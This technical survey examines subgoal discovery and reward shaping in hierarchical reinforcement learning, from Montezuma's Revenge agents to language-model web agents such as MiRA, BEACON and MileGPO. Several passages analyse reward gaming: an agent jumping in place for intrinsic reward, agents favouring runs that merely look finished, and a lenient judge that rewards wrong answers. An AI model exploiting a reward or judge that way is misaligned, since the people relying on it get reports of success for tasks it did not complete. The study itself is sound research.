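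## Replacing hand-chosen subgoals with discovered ones

A hand-made map still requires game-specific code. Two other methods kept h-DQN's split into a meta-controller and a controller and replaced only its list of objects. One took subgoals from the agent's experience. The other rewarded the controller for changing part of the screen, regardless of what was there.

### Clusters and unusual events

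Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, look for subgoals in the agent's memory of recent steps. Their program first finds anomalies, which are steps that differ sharply from the rest. When rewards are sparse, a step that earns a large reward is an anomaly, so the state it leads to becomes a subgoal. A sudden change of the whole screen also counts, because it usually means that the agent has entered a new room. Large penalties count too and produce a few bad subgoals, but Rafati and Noelle expect the meta-controller to learn to avoid them.

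The program then groups the remaining steps with k-means clustering, which starts with K centre points, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each centre becomes a subgoal. Rafati and Noelle argue that the states in a cluster are all about equally far from a reward, so one state can represent the rest.

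The researchers first tried this in a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 10 for getting a key, 40 for then reaching a lock, and −2 for hitting a wall. With K set to 4, the centres settled near the middle of each room. The researchers say they picked 4 because they knew the layout, but 6 and 8 worked about equally well, so that knowledge made little difference. After about 40,000 episodes, the agent solved the task every time, while an ordinary learner got stuck near the key.

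That comparison has the same weakness as h-DQN's six-state chain. The agent observes its coordinates but not whether it has the key, so the result is better evidence about memory than about discovered subgoals. The coordinates also make clustering easy, because states with similar coordinates are close together in the environment.

### Eleven subgoals in the key room

Training on Montezuma's Revenge had two phases, much like h-DQN's. The controller spent 2.5 million steps practising on random target locations. Every 100,000 steps, the program searched the agent's memory for anomalies and fitted 10 clusters. It found the key, the doors, ladders, platforms and the rope. Removing overlaps left 11 subgoals.

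The meta-controller was then trained too, and after about 2 million more steps it regularly chose the subgoals that led to the full 400 points. Training took about 4.5 million steps in total, close to h-DQN's 4.3 million, so the agent needed little extra experience to do without a hand-made list of subgoals. Like h-DQN, the agent learned only the first room.

However, clusters can only summarise places the agent has already been, and the key becomes an anomaly only after Joe has taken it, so something else had to get Joe to the key first.

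The random targets in the first phase were locations on the screen picked out by an edge detector, which left out empty areas. In *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery*, Rafati and Noelle (2019) ran Canny edge detection, a standard image-processing method, on a single image of the game. They assumed that edges suggest objects and that objects are good places to go.

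The 2019 paper also shows why the agent needed these targets. When Joe moved at random, he reached only two ladders and the rope, so no clustering of that experience could have found the key. The edge locations therefore served much of the purpose of h-DQN's object list by giving the agent intermediate targets on the way to the first reward. The clusters came later and gave the meta-controller a shorter list of subgoals. Neither paper tests whether the meta-controller could have learned just as well from the edge locations.

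Still, an edge detector contains much less knowledge of the game than h-DQN's list. It treats a ladder and a wall alike, and it would mark the skull as readily as the key. It can process any game's screen, though it would help less when a heavily patterned background produces edges everywhere. The rule about sudden changes of screen is more tailored to this game. It suits games that show one room at a time and would detect little in a game that scrolls.

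The completion test is harder to assess. In the grid, the agent reaches a subgoal by entering any state in its cluster. For Montezuma's Revenge, neither paper explains how the program detects that Joe has reached a subgoal. The subgoals are points on the screen, so the program presumably has to locate Joe, which was also part of what h-DQN's detector did.

People also set the threshold for an anomaly, the number of clusters, how often to refit them and how long the controller could pursue a subgoal. The number of clusters affects the distance between subgoals, and that distance may be why h-DQN failed when Le and colleagues left out a ladder. Rafati and Noelle varied the number of clusters in the grid but reported only one value for the game.

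Their reward rule improves on h-DQN's in one respect. The controller receives 1 for reaching the subgoal. On any other step it receives −1 or the task reward, whichever is lower. A penalty of −2 for hitting a wall therefore reaches the controller and gives it some reason to avoid routes with such penalties.

### Rewarding change instead of arrival

In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017) removed both the hand-chosen list of subgoals and the test for whether a subgoal had been completed. Their controller earns a reward at every step for changing a chosen part of what it sees, so it never completes a subgoal. The meta-controller chooses a part again every 100 steps.

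In the pixel-control version, a subgoal is one of 36 squares that together cover the screen. If the meta-controller picks square k, the controller earns

r(k) = 0.05 × (squared change in square k) / (squared change in the whole screen)

A 37th choice gives no intrinsic reward. In the feature-control version, a subgoal is one of 32 feature maps in the agent's own neural network. Each map responds to a visual pattern wherever it appears on the screen, and the network learns these patterns during training. The controller's intrinsic reward is 0.05 times the chosen map's share of the total change across all 32 maps.

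The controller also receives part of the task reward:

r = β × task reward + (1 − β) × intrinsic reward

With β at 0, the agents did very badly, because the controller could learn only behavior that achieved one of the subgoals. A β of 0.75 worked best in all four games of the first experiment. At that setting, feature control outperformed the other agents, including ordinary A3C, in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, and was competitive in Q*bert and Private Eye. Pixel control learned faster, but feature control generally scored higher after 100 million frames.

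The researchers also compared feature control with two earlier hierarchical agents. Its best scores in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Zaxxon were higher than option-critic's but lower than those of FeUdal Networks. In Montezuma's Revenge, it matched FeUdal Networks with less than a fifth of the experience. These comparisons are loose because only feature control was tested on versions of the games that randomly varied how long each action lasted.

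### Jumping for reward

An agent rewarded for causing change can repeat an action just to collect the reward. In one series of screenshots, Joe goes to the square the meta-controller chose and jumps around in it. In another, he reaches a square on the ladder. The meta-controller then picks a different square, but the controller has him take the key instead.

The numbers suggest how strong the pull of jumping could be. The researchers capped each task reward at 1, so with β at 0.75 the key is worth 0.75 to the controller. Jumping earns at most 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per step, or 1.25 in total if Joe continues forever with γ at 0.99. Suppose he could earn this maximum by staying put and nothing while walking. Fetching the key in n steps and then returning to the maximum rate would be worthwhile only if

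0.75 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ > 1.25 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

which holds for trips of up to 47 steps. The real pull is weaker, because the moving skull accounts for some of the change on the screen and Joe can earn part of the reward as he walks. The meta-controller, which learns from the task reward, can also pick squares along the way.

In a November 2017 update to the paper, however, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported that a flat A3C agent, which has no meta-controller, did as well in Montezuma's Revenge with the same mixture of rewards. They concluded that the advantage came mainly from the features the network learned while earning the intrinsic reward. The general-purpose subgoals had replaced the hand-made list, but they worked as a shaping reward, which the researchers acknowledge can distort the task.

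### What people still chose

| | Rafati and Noelle | Pixel control | Feature control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal list | Edge locations at first, then anomalies and 10 cluster centres | 36 squares and an empty choice | 32 feature maps that the network learns |
| Completion test | Entering a cluster in the grid; not explained for the game | None | None |
| Reward rule | 1 for arriving, −1 or less for other steps | Share of the change on the screen, plus task reward | Share of the change in the feature maps, plus task reward |
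| Training setup | 2.5 million steps of practice before the meta-controller learns | New subgoal every 100 steps | New subgoal every 100 steps; one setting varies by game |

Feature control's subgoals needed no adjustment for each game, but the number of consecutive steps from which its controller learns at once did. Raising this number from 20 to 100 greatly improved the score in Montezuma's Revenge but reduced the score in Frostbite to about the level of ordinary A3C. For the comparison with earlier agents, the researchers used 100 in Montezuma's Revenge and Zaxxon, and 20 in the other two games.

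### General assumptions and task-specific hints

Designer knowledge here means knowledge about a particular task, such as a hint to go to the bottom-left ladder in one room. It does not include the general idea that being able to change what you see is useful, which would apply equally in Frostbite, or a grid of 36 squares, which contains no information about where the key is.

Without the hints, the agent has to search longer. If it picks subgoals at random, it will produce a particular sequence of three about once in 216 attempts with h-DQN's six objects, once in 1,331 with 11 subgoals and once in 50,653 with 37 choices. These figures exaggerate the difference, because many sequences of squares would work equally well, but a list that fits every game will always include many subgoals that are useless in any one game.

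Researchers can still bring in knowledge of the task through a general assumption if they choose it because it works there. Someone who tries ten assumptions on Montezuma's Revenge and keeps the best has used the game to pick the subgoals, even if none of the ten is about ladders. The best check is to run the same method on other tasks. Feature control did reasonably well in most of seven games, with one setting adjusted. Rafati and Noelle's method has been tested only on a grid and one room, so there is less evidence that edges mark useful places elsewhere.

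A general assumption that passes this check should not count as designer knowledge. Dubey and colleagues found that people bring similar expectations to a new game. These expectations do not solve the game for them. However, the settings that researchers tune for each game should count as designer knowledge.

### Who decides what makes a good subgoal

A program that discovers subgoals needs a criterion for choosing them, and researchers have not agreed on one. Klissarov and colleagues sort most discovery methods by their "proxy objectives", which are properties that researchers expect useful options to have. Some methods search for bottlenecks, such as a doorway that many routes pass through. Others search for options that move the agent quickly across the environment, or for options whose effects are easy to tell apart.

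The survey finds that it is unclear how these objectives relate to the agent's overall goal, and that options suited to one task can do serious harm in another. The criterion used to discover subgoals can be a poor proxy for their usefulness, just as a hand-chosen subgoal can be a poor proxy for the overall goal.

Many criteria also require a threshold. One early method scores each state by how much more likely it is to appear in successful attempts than in failed ones, then makes subgoals of the states that score above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold. The method also requires the agent to have succeeded a few times already, so it can't help the agent reach the key for the first time.

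Option-critic learns its options from the task reward alone, so it needs no separate criterion for discovering them. But its options tend to shrink to a single step, or one option takes over the whole episode. Designers usually counter this by penalizing the agent for switching options, and they set the size of the penalty. Option-critic also needs a task reward that arrives often enough to learn from.

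A smaller group of methods starts from an explicit goal for the agent, such as planning in the fewest steps, visiting every state quickly or learning future tasks from little experience. Finding the best set of options is then a well-defined problem, but it is often NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore use approximations. Most of these methods also need a complete map of the states or enough data to build one. People still choose the goal, and for future learning they also choose which tasks the agent should prepare for.

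Discovering subgoals takes experience and computation that a hand-made list does not require. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a task's structure can take more of both than solving the task with a flat agent. Discovery is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse its options on many tasks.

### Novelty and predictability in 2026

Bagaria and colleagues choose subgoals by novelty. Their program creates a subgoal when the most novel state in a stretch of exploration scores more than one standard deviation above the running average. It then works out which parts of the image made that state novel. In one version, it replaces one part at a time with the same part of a more familiar image from around the same time, and keeps the parts whose replacement lowers the novelty most. The completion test checks only those parts, so a subgoal about the key need not depend on where the skull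 is.

The method beat flat agents in Montezuma's Revenge and two simpler environments. It also beat a version whose subgoals had to match the whole image. The researchers chose the measure of novelty, the thresholds and how closely an image must match. The candidate parts come from a standard contour detector or a pretrained model that divides images into objects. As with Rafati and Noelle's edges, a general-purpose vision program replaces a detector written for the game.

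*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) instead favours subgoals with predictable results. Its upper level gives a simulated four-legged robot a new subgoal every 10 steps, while a separate model learns how widely the robot's end states vary for each subgoal. A potential-based reward then steers the upper level towards subgoals whose end states vary less. The most predictable subgoal could be to stand still, but the researchers found that the robot kept making progress.

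In a task where a robot had to push a block into a gap and cross it, adding a reward for predictability raised the success rate to 37%, compared with 6% and 0% for two earlier methods. In a maze, where mistakes are easier to undo, the added reward made almost no difference. Srivastava and Jerath tuned its weight and tried five intervals between subgoals, finding that 10 steps worked best. They expect predictability to help most near bottlenecks and irreversible mistakes, so choosing this criterion requires some knowledge of the task.

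Some researchers still write subgoals for the key room by hand. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its upper level from five facts that its designers defined: whether Joe is at each of three ladders, whether he is at the right-hand door, and the status of the key. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the game into eight milestones that the agent must complete in order. The first requires Joe's lower edge to be within 8 pixels of the base of the first ladder. An existing program for Atari games supplies the objects' positions, so the designers no longer had to build a detector, but they still wrote the milestones and pixel limits.

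## Web agents whose subgoals are written by a language model

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out an instruction, such as finding an invoice or posting to a forum. During training it usually learns only at the end whether it succeeded, so its reward is sparse. Writing subgoals by hand is impractical because every instruction needs its own list. A large language model can write these lists and judge whether the agent has completed each item. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind use Gemini 2.5 Pro for both jobs. They call their training method MiRA.

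### From a plan to a reward

Gemini receives the instruction and a screenshot of the starting page, and is prompted to produce exactly four steps. The prompt also contains two worked examples for each type of website, in random order. The researchers revised the prompt until the subgoals gave a good indication of which runs would succeed.

One task on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, is to create a public project called "awesome-llms" and add three named people as members. Gemini's subgoals are, in slightly different words:

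1. Go to the page for creating a project.
2. Enter the name and make the project public.
3. Finish creating the project.
4. Add the three people on the members page.

Gemini then goes through a recorded run step by step and marks each subgoal as complete or incomplete. A separate model, taken from an earlier system called WebRL, decides whether the whole task succeeded and gives a task reward of 1 or 0 during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rewards used to train language models into three kinds, which come from models trained on labelled data, fixed rules, and language models prompted to act as judges. MiRA uses a trained model for the task reward and a prompted one for the subgoal checks.

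Four ticks in a whole run would give the agent little guidance, so the program spreads progress evenly over the steps between them. If the agent completes its j-th subgoal at step t_j and the next one at step t_j+1, the progress label for a step t in between is

p(t) = [ j + (t − t_j) / (t_j+1 − t_j) ] / K

where K is the number of subgoals. In Wang and colleagues' example, a run has three subgoals and nine steps, and the agent completes the first two subgoals at steps 2 and 4. Step 3 gets a label of 0.5. The agent completes the last subgoal at step 6 but needs three more steps to check its work and exit, so the label reaches 1 only at step 9. Step 7 gets (2 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.87.

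A network called the potential critic learns to predict these labels from the instruction, the agent's actions so far and the current page. It learns only from successful runs. For its initial training, the researchers also removed runs of 15 steps or more and runs that repeated an action more than five times. The agent's reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then

r′ = r + α · [ P(s′) − P(s) ]

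where r is the task reward, P is the predicted progress and α is 0.3. A successful run that takes the predicted progress from 0 to 1 earns a total of 0.3 on top of the 1 for success.

MiRA has no meta-controller. A single policy chooses every click, and the subgoals affect it only through this extra reward. The method is therefore a form of reward shaping, and the agent can still succeed by a route that skips some subgoals.

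Because the number of subgoals is fixed at four, some cover much more work than others. One task is to like every post by a particular user in a forum. Gemini's third subgoal is to like the first post, and its fourth is to like all the other visible posts. If 20 posts are visible, liking the first counts as much progress as liking the other 19. An agent could also complete all four subgoals while missing posts on later pages.

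### Results on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a benchmark of 165 tasks, mostly on a forum, GitLab, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier open system, WebRL, used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored 38.4% according to the paper's abstract, or 38.8% according to the paper's results table.

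Much of the improvement had nothing to do with subgoals, as a comparison of different ways of training the same Gemma model shows.

| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Demonstrations, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Demonstrations, then MiRA without the progress reward | About 35% |
| Demonstrations, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

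The progress reward therefore added about 8 percentage points, or 13 more tasks out of 165. MiRA's largest gains over WebRL on the same model were on the shop's administration pages (54.3% against 40.0%) and on GitLab (56.7% against 43.3%). Both scored 30.8% on the map.

Other parts of the method mattered about as much, so a designer who wrote excellent subgoals could still lose the benefit by choosing those parts badly. With a different rule for updating the policy, MiRA ended at about 33%. With a simpler estimate of how good each action was, it fell to about 25% in the early rounds of training and then recovered to just over 37%.

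MiRA also started from an agent that already succeeded on about 31% of tasks. The potential critic needs successful runs to learn from, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the progress reward doesn't help if the agent can't reach the first subgoal. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent that sometimes succeeds can learn faster, which is an easier problem than finding the key for the first time in Montezuma's Revenge.

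The same kind of list can help without any training. Gemini 2.5 Pro operates the browser and, at every step, checks which subgoals it has achieved, whether it has completed the current one and what remains. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%. The share of runs in which it got stuck repeating itself fell from 48% to 40%, but the share of runs that it ended with a wrong result rose from 9.5% to 12%.

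The gain from subgoals seems to depend on letting the model reason enough at each step. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per step, the agent with subgoals scored about 24%, hardly more than without them. Its score rose to about 32.5% with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but fell to about 26% with 16,384.

Gemini wrote and judged subgoals for a smaller model that ended up solving 43% of the tasks, although Gemini could solve only 23% by itself. Describing the stages of a web task is apparently easier than carrying them out. But the smaller model had also learned from demonstrations and practice, not only from Gemini's subgoals.

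### Does the progress reward bias the agent?

Wang and colleagues write that their milestones improve learning "without biasing the agent against the primary, ground-truth objective". They also say that their method does not follow classical potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged. They prove this guarantee in an appendix, but for a different reward from the one MiRA uses.

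The proof requires a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). MiRA's bonus has no γ, although its discount factor is 0.9. Writing Φ for αP, the bonus splits into two parts:

α · [ P(s′) − P(s) ] = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ) · Φ(s′)

The part in the first brackets on the right is a proper potential-based reward. The rest gives the agent a reward of up to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for each step in a state with high predicted progress.

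A larger problem is that a potential has to be 0 in the final state, but MiRA trains its critic to predict 1 at the end of a successful run. If a failed run looks nearly finished, the agent keeps almost the whole bonus.

This can change which policy is best. Ignoring discounting, the total bonus for a run is 0.3 times the rise in predicted progress. Suppose a careful agent succeeds 40% of the time, and its failed runs end at a predicted progress of 0.25. Its average reward is

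0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.565

A hasty agent succeeds only 30% of the time, but its failures all look finished, with a predicted progress of 1. Its average reward is

0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.60

The hasty agent earns more, although it does the task less often.

This effect is limited. With any discount factor, the total bonus is 0.3 times a weighted average of the predicted progress over the run, minus a constant set by the starting page. Since the predicted progress is between 0 and 1, the bonus can favour one policy over another by at most 0.3. The best policy for the shaped reward can therefore fall short of the best policy for the task by at most 0.3 in task return. This guarantee is weak on a long task, because with γ at 0.9, succeeding on the tenth step is worth only 0.39.

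However, the agent would gain little by repeatedly collecting the bonus. If it kept moving forward one subgoal and back, it would earn 0.075 each time and lose 0.075 one step later, when the loss counts for slightly less. Repeating this forever would be worth about 0.04 in total.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the progress reward can't distort the policy because a separate network, the value critic V, learns only from the success or failure of the task. But the policy learns from a score for each action,

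A = λ · [ r′ + γV(s′) − V(s) ] + (1 − λ) · [ G − V(s) ]

where G is the discounted sum of r′ over the rest of the run and λ is a weight. The shaped reward enters both halves. If V had learned from the shaped reward too, a proper potential would have cancelled out of the first half. Keeping V separate lets the progress reward through to the policy, which makes it more effective but not harmless.

Their other safeguard is to train the potential critic only on successful runs, so that its predictions reflect behaviour that leads to success. However, this training includes no examples of promising states that usually end badly, so it gives the critic no basis for rating them lower.

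The researchers tried five values of α, with the following success rates.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

Agents trained with larger bonuses did worse than agents trained with none, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent pursuing progress instead of completing the task. This fits the analysis above but doesn't prove it, since Okudo and Yamada found that a badly scaled bonus can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks in this test as held out, but they may have tuned α on the tasks they used for their main results, because all five percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the benchmark.

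Even a perfect potential would have preserved only the policies that score highest with the model that judges the whole task. If that model accepts a wrong answer, the agent can earn reward by giving it.

### Completing the list without doing the task

Wang and colleagues measured how well completed subgoal lists matched real success, using runs by an agent trained with MiRA. The agent succeeded at the task in 79% of the runs where Gemini marked every subgoal complete. Only 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal, so the agent often found a valid route that the list did not include. The smallest sample that fits these figures has 48 completed lists and 63 successful runs, so the percentages may be imprecise.

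These errors combine bad subgoals with bad judging, and the paper does not measure Gemini's accuracy as a judge separately. The share of subgoals a run completed was more informative about its success than whether it completed the whole list. When one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had completed the larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

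The training also changed how agents failed. Runs that got stuck fell from about 33% after imitation alone to about 21% with MiRA, but runs that ended with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues say all their trained agents became too ready to stop because training had rewarded them for ending successful runs. They add that the judge makes this worse because it tends to accept runs that reach the right page, often without checking the answer. An agent asked for an invoice's total could open the invoice, report the wrong number and still earn the reward. This documented weakness is in the judge of the whole task, not in the subgoals.

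A clearer test comes from BEACON, a method that Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, published in May. They trained small language models on household tasks in a text-only world called ALFWorld, on shopping tasks in a simulated store called WebShop and on simulated science experiments. Ordinary programs detect the milestones, for example from a message that the agent has picked up an object or from a move to a new page. If the agent reaches a milestone at step t_k, each step t since the previous milestone earns

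r(t) = R · 0.95^(t_k − t)

where R is the reward for a milestone. An action four steps before the milestone earns about 81% of R. Any steps after the last milestone earn nothing.

BEACON compares these rewards only between runs that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake does not count against a good early action. It adds a second score that compares the final outcomes of whole runs. With both scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, a standard method that uses only the final outcome.

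When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the score for the final outcome, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below the result with no milestones. They explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. A simpler explanation for part of the drop could be that, without that score, nothing may have rewarded the last stage of the task. On WebShop, where the milestones follow the path to a purchase more closely, the same change lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still above GRPO's 56.8%.

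There is also good evidence that milestones can reduce this kind of failure when the agent is still rewarded for the outcome. Late in training, 39% of runs with GRPO reached at least one milestone but failed the task, compared with 13% with BEACON. MiRA's progress reward also raised the number of tasks its agent finished. The stage rewards for robots described earlier had similarly mixed results.

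### Milestones from the agent's own runs

MileGPO, published in August 2026, uses no language model to write or judge subgoals. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, have the agent attempt each task eight times and merge the runs into a map of the situations it encountered. Any situation that a successful run passed through before the end can become a milestone. Its score is

score(v) = max( p(v) − p, 0 ) + m(v) + 0.25 · C(v)

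where p(v) is the success rate of the runs that visited situation v, p is the success rate of all eight runs, m(v) is the share of successful runs that visited v, and C(v) measures how many links v has to other situations.

Suppose four of the eight runs succeed, and three of those four pass through a certain page, along with one failed run. The page's success rate is 75%, compared with 50% overall, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, plus a little for its links. The starting page, which all eight runs visit, also scores 0 + 1 = 1, plus a little for its links, even though visiting it doesn't help predict whether a run will succeed.

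This may be one reason the discovered milestones did not help by themselves. The researchers added them to GraphGPO, a method that credits each action according to how close it brings the agent to success. They then added two corrections, first weighting each milestone by its score and then checking it against local evidence. The table gives success rates for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

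| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones, all with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted milestones with local checks (MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Qian, Wu and colleagues conclude that discovery alone can add noisy credit, but the evidence that this does harm is modest. The one-point difference on WebShop is smaller than the variation between evaluations, and each result seems to come from a single training run tested three times.

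The local checks test whether an action moved the agent closer to the goal and whether it succeeded more often than other actions taken from the same situation. On ALFWorld, a milestone that fails the first check loses all influence.

An example from the paper shows how hard it is to tell from a few runs why an agent succeeds. The task is to buy a green youth T-shirt, size extra small, for under $40. One run searched with the correct price limit and succeeded, and another searched for $40 to $50 and failed. The version with weighted milestones, before the local checks, gives more credit to the correct search. But both searches found the same $16.99 shirt, and the failed run bought it without selecting the youth fit, which seems a more likely cause of the failure. The successful run also made 22 clicks that changed nothing on the page. The failed run still scored 0.9 out of 1 for meeting most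 of the requirements, so a reward based on partial completion would hardly distinguish it from a success.

MileGPO rewards steps towards a milestone but does not penalise steps away from one. The same mistake made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a form of shaping that preserves the best policy. The danger is smaller than it was for the bicycle, because MileGPO compares actions taken from the same situation and does not add up milestone credit over a run. It also keeps a separate score for the final outcome.

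Like earlier methods that find subgoals in successful runs, it needs some successes to begin with. If all eight attempts fail, there are no milestones to reward.

### Stating how a subtask should be done

People sometimes care about how an agent reaches a subgoal as well as whether it gets there. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let a person state such wishes in ordinary words. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes them as the code for two reward functions:

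- r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask), for the upper level that chooses subtasks
- r_L(state, subtask, action), for the lower level that carries them out

The system, called L2HR, adds these to the task reward and to a reward for completing each subtask. People still have to supply both of those rewards and the list of subtasks.

In one simulated kitchen, the agent must carry apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The person wants it to alternate between apples and eggs, and to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward based on the current state and action can't express the preference for alternating, because the state doesn't record which object the agent delivered last. Avoiding the stool adds a penalty on the route, which the shortest-path subtask in the two-room gridworld didn't have.

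The researchers compared L2HR with a version in which GPT-4o wrote a single reward based on state and action. They counted how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the person's wishes as well as possible.

| Task | Single reward | L2HR |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Making a salad | 10% | 93% |

The samples are small, and the last two L2HR figures probably represent 9 of 13 policies and 13 of 14. In the kitchen with the stool, the single reward penalised the agent only when it picked up or put down an egg, so the agent did not learn to avoid the stool on the way. It did worse at this than an agent with no instructions about the stool.

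Thirty people also watched videos of the rescue and salad agents and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for delivering all supplies of one type before starting on the other was 4.76 with L2HR and 2.42 with the single reward. The average for chopping the salad ingredients in the requested order was 4.47 with L2HR and 1.70 with the single reward.

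Some of the rewards that GPT-4o wrote did not run, and others stopped the agent from completing its task. The researchers therefore had the model write eight versions at a time and discarded any that failed either way. This filter can't detect a reward that misinterprets the person's wishes, so somebody has to watch the agent to find that out.

These wishes are part of the task, unlike the ladder subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that chops the ingredients in a different order has therefore failed, even if that order is quicker. A language model can translate the wishes into code, but the person has to supply them.

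### Where the designer's work now sits

| | MiRA | BEACON | MileGPO | L2HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal list | Gemini writes four for each task | People choose milestones for each environment | The program finds them in the agent's runs | People supply the subtasks |
| Completion test | Gemini judges each step | Hand-written rules or signals from the environment | The agent reaches the same situation | People supply it with the subtasks |
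| Reward rule | 0.3 times the change in predicted progress, plus the task reward | A reward that fades with distance from the milestone, plus a score for the outcome | Credit for moving towards milestones, plus scores for distance to the goal and the outcome | Code from GPT-4o, plus the task and completion rewards |
| Training setup | Demonstrations, then six rounds of practice on tasks like those the agent failed | Eight attempts at each task | Eight attempts at each task, with some settings chosen for each environment | Several versions of each reward, with the failures discarded |

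In MiRA, people write the prompt that produces the lists of subgoals, rather than writing a list for each task. The prompt's examples show how to divide up tasks on particular websites, and its instruction to use four steps applies to every task. People also selected the pool of 1,573 tasks that supplied most of the agent's practice. This effort covers many tasks at once, whereas h-DQN's six objects were useful in only one room.

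The choice of teacher model brings in much more knowledge than the prompt does. Gemini learned how GitLab and online shops usually work during training, much as the language models that played Pokémon had already learned the story. Wang, Gooding and colleagues did not test a weaker teacher or subgoals written by people, so it is hard to say how much their result depends on Gemini. BEACON's experiments suggest that the placement of milestones matters a lot. When five random points in each run served as milestones, its success rate on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%. When the detectors missed half of the real milestones, the success rate was still 82.8%.

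BEACON does not require a language model for its milestones, but Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that designing its milestone detectors takes knowledge of each environment. MileGPO's designers did not have to build detectors, but they chose more than 20 numerical settings. Several of these differ between ALFWorld and WebShop, including the rule for keeping a milestone.

The judge needs the most attention because its mistakes can become rewards. In MiRA, the same model writes the subgoals and checks them, so a misreading of the instruction could affect both. For example, the researchers list a question about recent Xbox controllers as a task for the shopping site, but Gemini's plan starts with a search on Wikipedia, perhaps because one of the examples in its prompt does too. If Wikipedia is the wrong place to look, the judge would still mark the first subgoal as complete when the agent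 went there. Training the potential critic only on successful runs limits the effect of these errors, since useless detours should rarely appear in those runs.

Someone also has to check the judge against tasks whose outcomes are already known. Wang, Gooding and colleagues did this for the subgoals by comparing completed lists with real success, and they used the results to improve the prompt. With MiRA, the designer has to decide whether a model that is wrong about one completed list in five is reliable enough to train on, whereas h-DQN required a designer to decide when Joe had reached a ladder.
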